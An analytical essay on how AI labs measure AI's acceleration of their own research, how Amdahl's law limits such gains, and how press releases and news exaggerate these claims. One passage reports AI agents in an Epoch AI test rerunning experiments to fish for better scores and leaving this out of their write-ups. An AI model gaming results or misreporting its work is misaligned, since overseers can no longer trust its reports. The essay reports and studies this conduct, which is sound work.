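Cutting the time a task takes by 18% makes the work about 1.2 times as fast, whereas producing four times as much would require cutting the time by 75%. The finding shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down, though it doesn't refute Anthropic's staff, who had a stronger model and do different work. If Anthropic's staff were also off by 40 points, a task they thought took 25% of the usual time would take 65%, and the fourfold gain would shrink to about 1.5 times. Nobody knows whether the error carries over like this. METR says only that surveys have tended to find bigger gains than field experiments, and that the size of the exaggeration is hard to determine.

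### Speed and judgment on selected tasks

The 52-fold speedup is the largest of Anthropic's multiples and the easiest to misread. Mythos Preview achieved it on a test, which Anthropic repeats, of how much Claude can speed up a small training program. If the original program took 52 minutes to run, Mythos Preview's version would take about one. A year earlier, Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup. A skilled human needs four to eight hours of work to reach fourfold.

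The multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting program is. A carefully tuned one would leave little to gain. Anthropic says in the footnote that nobody should read the result as a real-world training speedup, and that comparing models with each other, or with a person on the same task, is more informative. The main text limits the claim to "optimizing steps within a clearly defined experiment," but a reader who skips the footnotes could easily think that Anthropic now trains its models 52 times faster.

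The 64% figure also depends on the choice of task, since it covers only moments when a researcher was about to go off course. When the researcher's next move was already strong, Claude's suggestion was better 20% of the time. Together, the two results give a rough estimate for a whole session if both sets of moments are typical of their kind, which Anthropic doesn't claim. If researchers went wrong at one in five moments, Claude's suggestion would be better about 29% of the time (0.64 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.8). It would be better more than half the time only if researchers went wrong at over two-thirds of moments.

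The trend is more informative than the level. On the set where researchers had gone off course, Anthropic's best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Since the human choices stayed the same, the models' suggestions must have improved, at least according to the Claude judge. Anthropic ran the comparison set to check that judge for bias, and the 20% result suggests that the judge doesn't simply prefer whatever an AI system proposes.

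### Agent hours, spending and interventions

OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight-hour human workday, by eWeek's calculation. One agent running around the clock for each person would come to 3.0. In practice, people run several agents at once for shorter periods, and the total includes "subagents" that other agents start. For the human side of the ratio, OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

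OpenAI repeated the figure in a September essay about its business. It noted there that people still set the research priorities, but left out the warning that the overall pace of research probably won't keep up. By October, average running time had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI.

The $600 figure is what an outside customer would have paid for the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI in August. It isn't what that use cost OpenAI, which doesn't pay those prices. The top tenth of researchers used more than $7,000 worth a day. The median rose to $2,400 in October, but this doesn't mean researchers got four times as much done, because the increase could come from more agents, longer tasks or more expensive models.

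Unlike the other figures, the one on interventions makes OpenAI's agents look less capable. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and grouped tasks by how long they would have taken a person. A one-line correction and an hour of rescue work both count as interventions. The figure also leaves out failed tasks and tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine.

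OpenAI's November update uses a simpler measure, the share of delegated tasks that agents finish without help. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Better models might explain the improvement, but the mix of tasks also changed over those months, and researchers may have got better at choosing tasks that AI does well. METR's trial had the opposite selection problem, because developers kept the tasks that AI does best out of it.

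### From faster tasks to faster research

Even a perfect measurement of one task wouldn't show how much faster a whole project goes. Anthropic's essay brings in Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a process speeds up. Let *p* be the share of the original time that goes into the part AI speeds up, and *s* the number of times faster that part becomes. The overall speedup is

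*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The bottom of the fraction is the new total time as a share of the old. It is the unchanged part, 1 − *p*, plus the shortened part, *p*/*s*.

Suppose a project needs 40 hours, half of them for coding. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, those 20 hours shrink to 2.5. The other 20 hours don't change, so the project takes 22.5 hours, and the overall speedup is about 1.8 times. If coding makes up 80% of the project, 32 hours shrink to four, and the project takes 12 hours, a speedup of 3.3 times. Even if coding took no time, the overall speedup would be at most 2 times in the first case and 5 times in the second.

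The law also shows that a large speedup in one task may barely speed up the whole project. A 52-fold speedup of something that takes up 5% of a project makes the whole project only about 1.05 times as fast. For a researcher to produce four times as much, an eightfold speedup would have to apply to about 86% of the work, and writing eight times as many lines of code isn't an eightfold speedup.

The formula is accurate only if the non-coding work takes as long as before, and it may not. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because there is so much more code to check. Suppose that five of the 20 non-coding hours in the first project went to review, and that review now takes ten. The project then takes 27.5 hours, and the overall speedup drops from 1.8 times to less than 1.5. AI can also reduce the time people spend on review by doing some of it. Anthropic already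 has Claude check proposed changes, and found in a retrospective test that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site.

Computing power also limits how many experiments researchers can run. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number per person in August 2026, but they had much more computing power than the year before, so the increase can't all be due to AI agents. In its November update, OpenAI lists experiments and lines of code as "outputs" of its research, alongside an index of model capabilities. The index is closer to measuring what a lab is trying to produce, since researchers can write more code and run more experiments without producing a better model.

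Measuring progress in the models themselves avoids some of these problems. METR (2026) pointed out in July that accounts of AI's contributions to research are "biased towards successes," which is less of a problem when measuring how fast capabilities improve. But faster progress shows up late, and the measure doesn't separate AI's contribution from those of people and computing power.

METR tried this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to staff and internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the 1.9 estimate fell to 1.4.

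This figure is the best outside evidence on overall pace, and it is much lower than 8 or 52, as expected from Amdahl's law. But it covers only well-specified tasks, and METR had no comparison group showing how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI. Readers also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

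The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a threshold. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version METR read gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but omitted how close it was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

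### What agents achieve on their own

The labs' figures mostly describe people and AI working together. In two outside tests from 2026, agents instead worked on a research problem on their own.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that asked models to invent a new method for improving an AI model after its initial training. Claude Fable 5 and GPT‑5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours on specialized chips and had no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that method, an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

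Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but it also made training much slower, and some of its gain came from rerunning nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 found no real improvement. It had also rerun experiments, "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), as it wrote while working. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own reruns at all.

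These write-ups are a reason for caution about using AI to measure AI's success. Anthropic and OpenAI both use AI systems to judge how well agents did. Those systems judge other sessions rather than report on their own, so they may not share the problem, but people should check a sample of their verdicts.

Newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, did better on the test but still fell short of the original result. So agents had trouble both coming up with the idea and carrying it out. The test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that current models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

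Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents research problems with no one score to improve. They took the research questions from two papers submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet public. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and separate computing credits to write a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6. One got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

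The agents handled the engineering well, reviewing the literature, repairing broken computing setups and running hundreds of experiments without help. Nearly all the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' initial ideas resembled those of the human authors, but the agents abandoned good ideas after small, weak tests. One had set aside 42 hours for exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

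The agents also made poor use of criticism. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they didn't fix the weak experiments. These changes made the papers more honest but not worth publishing. One human reviewer called the result "dense and heavily hedged."

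The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than an outside reviewer would have been. Two papers are also a very small sample. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT‑5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

Much of the apparent conflict with the labs' figures disappears when the tasks are compared. Anthropic says that Claude writes code and runs well-specified experiments very well but has "large performance gaps" in choosing goals. Kirgis and colleagues similarly found that their agents were excellent at engineering but had poor judgment about what was worth pursuing. The Claude agents that did well on Anthropic's weak-supervisor problem were working toward a numerical score, which the agents in the Kirgis study didn't have.

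Supervision explains much of the remaining difference. An OpenAI researcher can notice after an hour that an agent has picked a bad approach and redirect it. The task can then count as a success with one intervention, and the researcher may have saved most of a day. Left alone for six days, the same agent might spend all six on the bad approach. Researchers also choose which jobs to hand over, whereas an outside tester gives the agent the whole problem, including the parts a researcher would have kept.

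The models also change quickly, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure. The Rundown AI says staff interviewed for OpenAI's November update complained about agents' research judgment and credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT‑6 Astra. For GPT‑6.2 Astra, released the same month, they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights about the initial stage of training.

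The remaining disagreement is about which kind of work matters more. Anthropic thinks that most progress comes from scaling up and fixing what breaks, which agents already do well. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect agents to make quick gains where success is easy to check, such as in making models more efficient, but doubt that this will lead to broad self-improvement. If Anthropic is right, agents can already speed up most of the work that drives progress, so *p* in Amdahl's formula is large. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development at the leading labs depends on open-ended research.

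## How exaggeration passes from press releases to news

When a news story exaggerates what a lab's figure means, either the lab or the journalist could be responsible. The best evidence about who is usually responsible comes from health news, where a group at Cardiff University has compared scientific papers with the press releases and news stories about them.

### Comparing the paper, the release and the story

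For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011. For each release, they found the peer-reviewed paper behind it and any stories in the national press, for a total of 668 stories. A second person also coded about a quarter of the material, and the two coders agreed 91% of the time.

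The coders looked for three kinds of exaggeration. A release or story could give more direct health advice than the paper did, apply a study of animals or cells to people, or turn a correlation into a cause. If people who drink more wine get more cancer, wine might be the cause, but wine drinkers might also smoke more. To record how far each text went, the coders placed its main claim on a seven-level scale:

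| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. No statement | (nothing to compare) |
| 2. No relationship | Wine does not affect cancer risk |
| 3. Correlational | Wine is associated with cancer |
| 4. Ambiguous | Wine is linked to cancer risk |
| 5. Conditional causal | Wine might increase cancer risk |
| 6. Can cause | Wine can increase cancer risk |
| 7. Causal | Wine increases cancer risk |

The coders took the main claim of a release or story from its title and first two sentences, and the main claim of a paper from anywhere in its abstract or discussion. They scored the strongest wording they found, and counted a story as exaggerated if it scored higher than the paper. They didn't judge whether the stronger claim was true.

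Readers don't consistently rank levels 3 to 5 of the scale, so the Cardiff group later reanalyzed the 2011 data, counting as exaggerated only claims that rose to "can cause" or "causes." This reduced the share of releases with exaggerated causal claims from 33% to 19%. News stories still tended to exaggerate when releases did.

### How often stories repeat an exaggeration

On the original scale, 33% of press releases exaggerated a causal claim, 36% exaggerated what an animal or cell study meant for people, and 40% exaggerated advice. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the stories about it did too, compared with 18% when the release didn't.

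Sumner and colleagues also express this gap as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If *p*₁ is the share of stories that exaggerate after an exaggerated release, and *p*₀ the share that exaggerate after any other release, then

odds ratio = [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

For exaggerated releases, the odds that a news story also exaggerated are 0.81 / 0.19, or about 4.3 exaggerated stories for every one that didn't exaggerate. For the other releases, the odds are 0.18 / 0.82, or about 0.22. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of roughly 20, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.6 to 51. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association, so this association is strong, though the wide interval means its size is uncertain.

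News stories were 4.5 times as likely to exaggerate when the press release did (81% against 18%), although the odds ratio was 20. For animal and cell studies, they were about nine times as likely, and the odds ratio was 56. Odds ratios differ most from ratios of probabilities when an outcome is common. A headline saying that bad press releases make news 20 times more likely to exaggerate would get the number wrong and present a correlation as a cause.

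Based on the percentages, about 75 of the 92 stories that followed a release with an exaggerated causal claim were also exaggerated, as were about 30 of the 169 that followed other releases. So for roughly seven in ten exaggerated stories, the release had already exaggerated.

Scientists share responsibility with press officers for exaggerated releases, since universities rarely issue a release without the scientists' approval. A later Cardiff study, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020), estimated that 40% of papers with only correlational evidence already made causal claims. The Cardiff definition of exaggeration doesn't count a release that repeats such a claim, so the method misses any overstatement that starts in the paper.

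The association also doesn't prove that releases cause exaggerated news. Anyone writing about certain findings may be tempted to exaggerate them, so a journalist who never read the release might overstate them in the same way. But journalists rely heavily on releases, so a direct influence is likely.

### Later studies

Three later studies repeated the comparison with other releases. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 releases from eight leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet*. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) examined 348 releases from 2014 and 2015 from the original 20 universities. *Overdreven gezondheidsnieuws* ("Exaggerated health news"; Schat, Bossema and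 colleagues, 2018) examined 129 releases from Dutch universities and university hospitals, using a slightly shorter scale.

For causal claims, the four studies found:

| Releases | Stories exaggerating after an exaggerated release | Stories exaggerating after another release | Exaggerated releases that got coverage | Other releases that got coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK universities, 2011 | 81% | 18% | 57% | 50% |
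| Journals, 2011 | 80% | 26% | 66% | 49% |
| UK universities, 2014–15 | 82% | 16% | 57% | 56% |
| Dutch universities, 2015 | 92% | 6% | 71% | 49% |

In one Dutch case, a paper reported that people in creative jobs were less likely to have Parkinson's disease, but both the press release and the news claimed that creative jobs protect against it. When a newspaper's fact-checker got in touch, one of the researchers complained that the news had misreported her results. Schat and colleagues also noticed that news stories often copied press releases word for word.

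The result for health advice did not replicate. In the 2014–15 sample, 49% of stories exaggerated advice when the release did and 60% when it didn't, which is not a clear difference. Bratton and colleagues suspect the problem was their definition of exaggeration. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a responsible journalist may warn readers not to eat too much of it. The coders would have had to count this warning as exaggeration because it wasn't in the paper.

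Exaggeration about animal studies again carried over into the news, but its rate in press releases had fallen from 36% to 21%. Between the two measurements, most of the universities had signed an agreement to be open about animal research. Some press officers and researchers had told the Cardiff group that they left animals out of releases to avoid identifying the laboratories. So some of what looked like hype had another motive, and the universities' shared commitment to openness may have reduced it.

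### Whether exaggeration wins coverage

The Cardiff group concludes that exaggerating brings little or no extra news coverage. That may be slightly too confident for causal claims, because exaggerated releases got coverage at least a little more often than the others in all four studies. In the three studies that report counts, a combined 72 of 116 exaggerated releases got coverage (62%), compared with 166 of 336 others (49%). The fourth, from 2014–15, found almost no difference, so the overall gap is probably smaller.

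Only the Dutch study found a statistically significant gain in coverage for exaggerated releases, and that result depends on very few of them. Of the 21 exaggerated releases, 15 got coverage. They were 1.45 times as likely to get it as releases without exaggeration, with a confidence interval of 1.02 to 2.04. If only 14 had got coverage, the interval would have run from about 0.93 to 1.96, which includes no gain.

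Even if exaggerated releases do get more news coverage, the wording might not be the cause, since more exciting research may attract both exaggeration and reporters. An experiment that Bratton and colleagues describe avoided this problem by giving trainee journalists releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and whether there was a caveat. Neither seemed to affect which stories the trainees chose. They mostly said they chose by the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience.

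Press officers may also worry that journalists will ignore a release with caveats or leave the caveats out. The 2016 study tested both fears on the journal releases and the earlier university ones combined. Only 14% of the releases about correlational research included a caveat about cause and effect. Of the releases with a caveat, 63% got coverage, compared with 47% of those without. Caveats appeared in 46% of the stories when the release had one, and in 10% when it didn't.

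Caveats in press releases didn't seem to deter journalists from covering a study, although more than half of the stories left them out. Sumner and colleagues warn that journalists might ignore caveats more often if every release had them. They also found that exaggerated releases were no more likely than others to include a caveat, which suggests that their writers weren't using caveats to balance strong claims.

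### The randomized trial

Only randomly altering a press release's wording can show for certain that the wording changes the news. Adams, Challenger and colleagues did this in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), using 312 draft releases that nine UK press offices sent them shortly before publication.

The trial tested two changes to press releases. The first, claim alignment, matched the headline and main claim to the evidence. The researchers suggested words such as "may" or "linked" if a study was only correlational, and let a direct causal claim stay if it was an experiment. The second added a sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect. The researchers randomly assigned each release to get one change, both or neither, and those that got neither received a harmless edit such as "drink" for "beverage." Press offices could reject any suggestion.

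Adams and colleagues first compared the 2,257 resulting stories by the group each press release had been randomly assigned to, whether or not the press office used the suggestions. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had tried to align the release with the evidence, and 52% when they hadn't. They then compared the stories by the release's final wording, regardless of group. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did, and 32% when it didn't.

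The first difference is so much smaller mainly because the randomized groups had similar releases. About 76% of release headlines were aligned in the groups meant to get that change, compared with 70% in the others. Many drafts were already well aligned, perhaps because the press offices knew they were in a trial or had joined because they were already becoming more careful. The press offices also accepted only 41% of the suggested headline changes.

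The randomized groups' releases differed by only six percentage points, which can't make much difference to the news. Even if the releases' wording caused the whole 28-point gap in the second comparison (60% against 32%), the expected difference in news between the randomized groups would be less than two points (0.06 × 28), and the observed difference was four. The two results are therefore compatible, but the randomized one is too small to confirm that wording caused the larger gap. Releases with careful headlines may also have come from more careful press offices or covered subjects that journalists treat more cautiously.

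The four-point difference is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it came entirely from the group with both aligned claims and the added sentence. News headlines matched the evidence 62% of the time in that group, compared with 52% with no real changes, 49% with alignment alone and 52% with the added sentence alone. The trial was too small to test combinations reliably, so this pattern could be chance, but the results give no sign that aligning claims works on its own.

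The results were similar for the added sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect. Stories explained this 15% of the time in the groups assigned the sentence and 10% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. When releases were grouped by their final wording instead, 20% of stories explained it if the release did, and under 1% if it didn't. Neither change clearly reduced coverage in the randomized comparison.

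Better releases would still leave some exaggerated news. Bratton and colleagues (2020) found that the share of releases overstating a cause fell from 28% in early 2014 to 13% in early 2015, after the first Cardiff study came out. Their results suggest that about 70% of stories exaggerate after an overstated release and 15% after any other. The expected share of exaggerated stories is then

2014: 0.70 × 28% + 0.15 × 72% ≈ 30%
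2015: 0.70 × 13% + 0.15 × 87% ≈ 22%

The observed shares were 30% and 20%, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. By the same arithmetic, if no press release contained exaggeration, about 15% of stories still would. The rate of overstated releases had been only 19% in 2011, so 2014 may have been a bad year, and the drop that followed may have had nothing to do with the Cardiff study.

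### What carries over to AI labs

The Cardiff method needs a separate paper to compare with the press release, and AI labs often don't have one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* was both the research report and the publicity for it. Someone could compare the essay's introduction with its footnotes, but no outside reviewers had to approve the footnotes first.

The seven-level scale fits some of the labs' claims. Anthropic's engineers merged more code as Claude improved, which is a correlation. Saying that Claude made them eight times as productive would be a causal claim, which line counts can't support. But the scale would miss Fortune's change from "effort" to "output," because the two statements are equally definite.

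AI labs also sell the systems they describe. Universities benefit from publicity too, and Sumner and colleagues mainly blame exaggeration on competition between universities and pressure on journalists to produce more in less time. Journal releases exaggerated causal claims less often than university releases (21% against 33%), possibly because journals compete less for attention. If competition is the reason, labs competing for customers and investors may well exaggerate more than universities or journals. But a lab may want to understate its progress when a higher figure would cross one of its own safety thresholds.

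The findings about coverage matter less for the big labs. About half of the health releases got no coverage, whereas a major announcement from OpenAI or Anthropic will make the news however it is worded. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a study of 12,000 articles from 2025, puts OpenAI's share of all coverage of AI companies at 22% and Anthropic's at 4%. Carma sells media monitoring, and these shares don't show how often individual announcements got coverage. Still, a company that gets this much attention has little reason to fear that adding a caveat will keep an announcement out of the news.

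It's less clear whether journalists would copy a lab's wording as closely as they copy a university's. A big AI announcement attracts many reporters, who can interview the lab's staff and call its critics, so the press release may matter less. But reporters can't inspect most of a lab's internal data, so they depend more on the lab's description. Either way, the 81% figure shouldn't be applied to AI news. The more general finding, that news stories tend to state the main claim as strongly as the press release does, is more likely to hold.

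Evidence from computing research is much thinner. *Disseminating Research News in HCI* (2020) reports human–computer interaction researchers' experiences with the press. One university's release wrongly named the US Department of Defense as a project's funder. The university retracted the claim, but a reporter who had called to ask about it repeated it despite an explicit correction, and it stayed in international news for days. Other researchers described journalists picking some statements from a release and ignoring the rest. That changes the emphasis without making any single claim stronger, so the Cardiff scale wouldn't detect it.

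### Industry's influence on AI news

Studies of AI news mostly examine who gets quoted and how positive the coverage is. The Reuters Institute's 2018 study *An Industry-Led Debate* analyzed eight months of reporting in six UK news outlets. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen, the institute's director, reports that nearly 60% of the articles in the study were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. He concludes that journalists covering AI often take claims about the technology at face value.

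Industry voices were even more prominent in a later study of The New York Times. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in the newspaper's AI articles from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. The newspaper tended to call industry insiders "AI experts," while one article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert." The study was short and covered only one newspaper, and its author worked at a public-interest firm focused on the politics of technology. A high share of industry quotes doesn't show that reporters believed what they were told.

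Other studies find more skepticism in news coverage. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. The coverage was generally cautious, but more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers. Research described in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* also found that reporting in American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from 2020 to 2023 was more critical than people had assumed.

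Corvinus University of Budapest's publicity for the Vicsek study may exaggerate its findings. The university's *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI's future* (2026) says that optimistic or pessimistic media framing "strongly influenced" expectations about AI, "according to new research." But Vicsek and colleagues analyzed what newspapers printed and didn't measure how it affected readers. They do argue, from earlier research, that the news shapes how people see new technology, but they also say that such effects have limits.

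The largest of these studies, *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), used AI models to identify the tone and implied lesson of 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East. It compared them with 4,000 articles that weren't mainly about AI. The articles date from January 2022 to September 2024. About 33% of the North American AI articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions.

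But North American news is more negative in general. Among the articles on other subjects, 41% were negative, so coverage of AI was less negative than the rest of the news. North American AI articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson than those from elsewhere, but this gap shrank to five points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone. The worry in an article about AI may therefore come as much from journalists' habits as from anything specific to AI.

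These findings are easier to reconcile if a lab can influence a story's subject without influencing its tone. A reporter can take the topic and figures from a lab, quote a critic, and write an article that is both industry-led and negative. None of these studies compares a lab's text with the stories based on it, so they can't show how often stories present the figures more strongly than the lab did.

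Negative coverage may also do less to correct claims about recursive self-improvement than to correct other kinds of hype. If a company exaggerates how well its product works, a skeptical reporter has a reason to look for problems. But a claim that AI could soon build its own successors makes the technology sound both impressive and frightening, so a reporter looking for danger can repeat or even strengthen it without seeming to do the company a favor.

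## How the press reported the labs' 2026 accounts of self-improvement

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on June 4, 2026, and outlets from Philadelphia to Singapore covered it within a day. Outsiders can't check most of the essay's data, but they can compare its text with the news stories. This section compares them on how close recursive self-improvement (RSI) is, how much of the company's code Claude writes, and whether Anthropic asked for a pause in AI development.

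Headlines differed across six prominent outlets. Axios wrote that AI "could soon help build its own successors." A CNN wire story by Isidore used "will" instead of "could" in the headline that appeared on the site of the Colorado television station KRDO, *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself*. Engadget's *Anthropic proposes a global slowdown of AI development* and Thomson's *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, for Bloomberg, both led with the proposed slowdown. The headline of Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, covered both subjects by adding "and urges a global pause on development." Only Scientific American's headline, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, mentioned any doubts.

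In the table, "stronger" means stronger than Anthropic's essay, as in the Cardiff comparisons of health news with its sources. The ratings are judgment calls, and no second coder checked them. The table gives examples of how wording can change, but six well-known outlets aren't a representative sample, so it can't show how often this happens.

| Outlet | How close RSI is | How much code Claude writes | Whether Anthropic asked for a pause |
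|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Headline mixed, opening stronger | No figure | No mention |
| CNN | Headline stronger, opening slightly stronger | No figure | Opening equal |
| Bloomberg | Equal | No figure | Equal |
| Engadget | Roughly equal | No figure | Headline and opening stronger, conditions later |
| Fortune | Slightly stronger | Equal | Headline and opening stronger, conditions later |
| Scientific American | Headline slightly stronger, opening stronger | Equal | Opening equal, later text stronger |

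### How close self-improvement is

Anthropic's main statement about timing is that recursive self-improvement (RSI) "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for." This compares RSI's arrival with institutions' readiness, without giving a date. The statement would still be true if RSI were ten years away and governments needed fifteen years to prepare. The essay's timeline of AI development gives "20XX?" as the date for the stage at which Claude improves itself.

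Axios, Fortune and Scientific American all wrote "could soon" in their headlines. This is a small change from Anthropic's wording, and the essay's urgent tone encourages it. Anthropic points out, for example, that arms-control agreements took decades to build and adds, "We don't have that long." But "soon" is a forecast about AI, whereas Anthropic's original sentence is at least half about institutions.

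The CNN headline on KRDO's site went further, replacing a possibility with a prediction. Isidore's first sentence said only that AI models "may soon" be able to develop themselves. Axios instead put "could" in its headline and "will" in its opening line. The word "help" also made Axios's headline weaker than the facts, since the essay's main finding was that Claude was already helping to build its successors.

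Further down, Isidore wrote that the industry is "much closer to self-improving AI than previously expected." Anthropic doesn't make that comparison with earlier forecasts. Scientific American was the most skeptical of the six, yet it said Anthropic had claimed that AI "may be on the cusp" of RSI, so its readers saw critics reject a stronger claim than Anthropic had made.

A second station, 6abc in Philadelphia, gave the CNN story by Isidore (2026) a much more alarming headline, *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*, and added that the company "calls for global freeze on development." The two stations ran nearly identical text, so the difference must come from whoever wrote the headlines. Anthropic had written that full RSI "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems," but it had also described a more hopeful possibility, in which AI systems work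 out how to make their successors safe, or have the sense to stop if they can't.

Philstar (2026), in a report from the news agency AFP, presented the danger as current, saying the latest models were "beginning to show signs they could escape human control." The closest statement in the essay is that rare misbehavior in today's models could compound as they build their successors. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations described development time shrinking "from months to literally seconds," a speed the essay does not mention.

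One discrepancy is harder to blame on the press. Axios quoted Anthropic's essay as saying that "in the near future" AI systems could build more capable successors, and that each Claude could come from the last "without human involvement." The version on Anthropic's site says "in the future" and that Claude could continuously improve future versions of itself. Euronews (2026) quoted this milder wording a day after publication. Axios may have worked from an advance copy. If so, the phrase "without human involvement," which CNN and Fortune also used, may have come from Anthropic even though it isn't in the published text.

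Later accounts of the essay also added a date that it doesn't contain. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicting that "by the end of 2028, it's more likely than not" that an AI system could make a better version of itself completely autonomously. Clark called this "my prediction." On June 4, SiliconANGLE (2026) included a version of it in its report on the essay, crediting Clark with the view that some models could be capable of RSI "within just two years," about six months earlier than the date he gave Axios. Two weeks later, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) attributed the two-year warning to the essay itself, and so presented Clark's personal forecast as a company finding.

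### How much code Claude writes

Only two of the six stories, in Fortune and Scientific American, reported how much code Claude writes. Both said that Claude now produces more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, which matches the essay.

*RSI Is the New AGI* left out the word "merged" when it shortened Anthropic's claim to "80 percent of Anthropic's code is authored by Claude." Without that word, the claim could refer to all the code the company has. Anthropic was describing the new code it was adding as of May 2026. If a company has 5 million lines that people wrote and merges another million, 80% of them from Claude, then Claude has written 80% of the new code but only about 13% of the total (0.8 million out of 6 million).

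The Decoder used a larger number in its headline, reporting that Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code. This matches what Anthropic's leaders have said, but it is a looser estimate from a footnote, and it makes Claude look better than the essay's measurement does.

Press reports gave different baselines for the claim that engineers ship eight times as much code. Anthropic's introduction compares current output with 2021–2025, and the Miami Herald repeated that period. Nolan wrote "before 2025," and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* gave 2021 to 2024. These last two versions are probably more accurate than Anthropic's introduction because, according to the body of the essay, the rise had already begun in 2025.

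Neither Fortune nor Scientific American reported Anthropic's warning that counting lines of code "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. Scientific American did quote Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who said the coding evidence shows a helpful technology rather than "a great leap." His comment gives readers a reason for doubt, but a weaker one than Anthropic's own warning would have, because they can dismiss an outside critic as someone who doesn't know what happens inside the company.

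Bloomberg left out the code figures but exaggerated another claim about productivity. Thomson wrote that AI is advancing to the point where it "will make human labour thousands of times more efficient or even replace it." In one of Anthropic's three scenarios, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or 100,000, which is 100 to 1,000 times as much per person. Thomson's "thousands" exceeds the upper figure, and the word "will" presents a scenario as a prediction. A longer version of the story, Thomson (2026), changed "will" to "can" but kept "thousands."

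### Whether Anthropic asked for a pause

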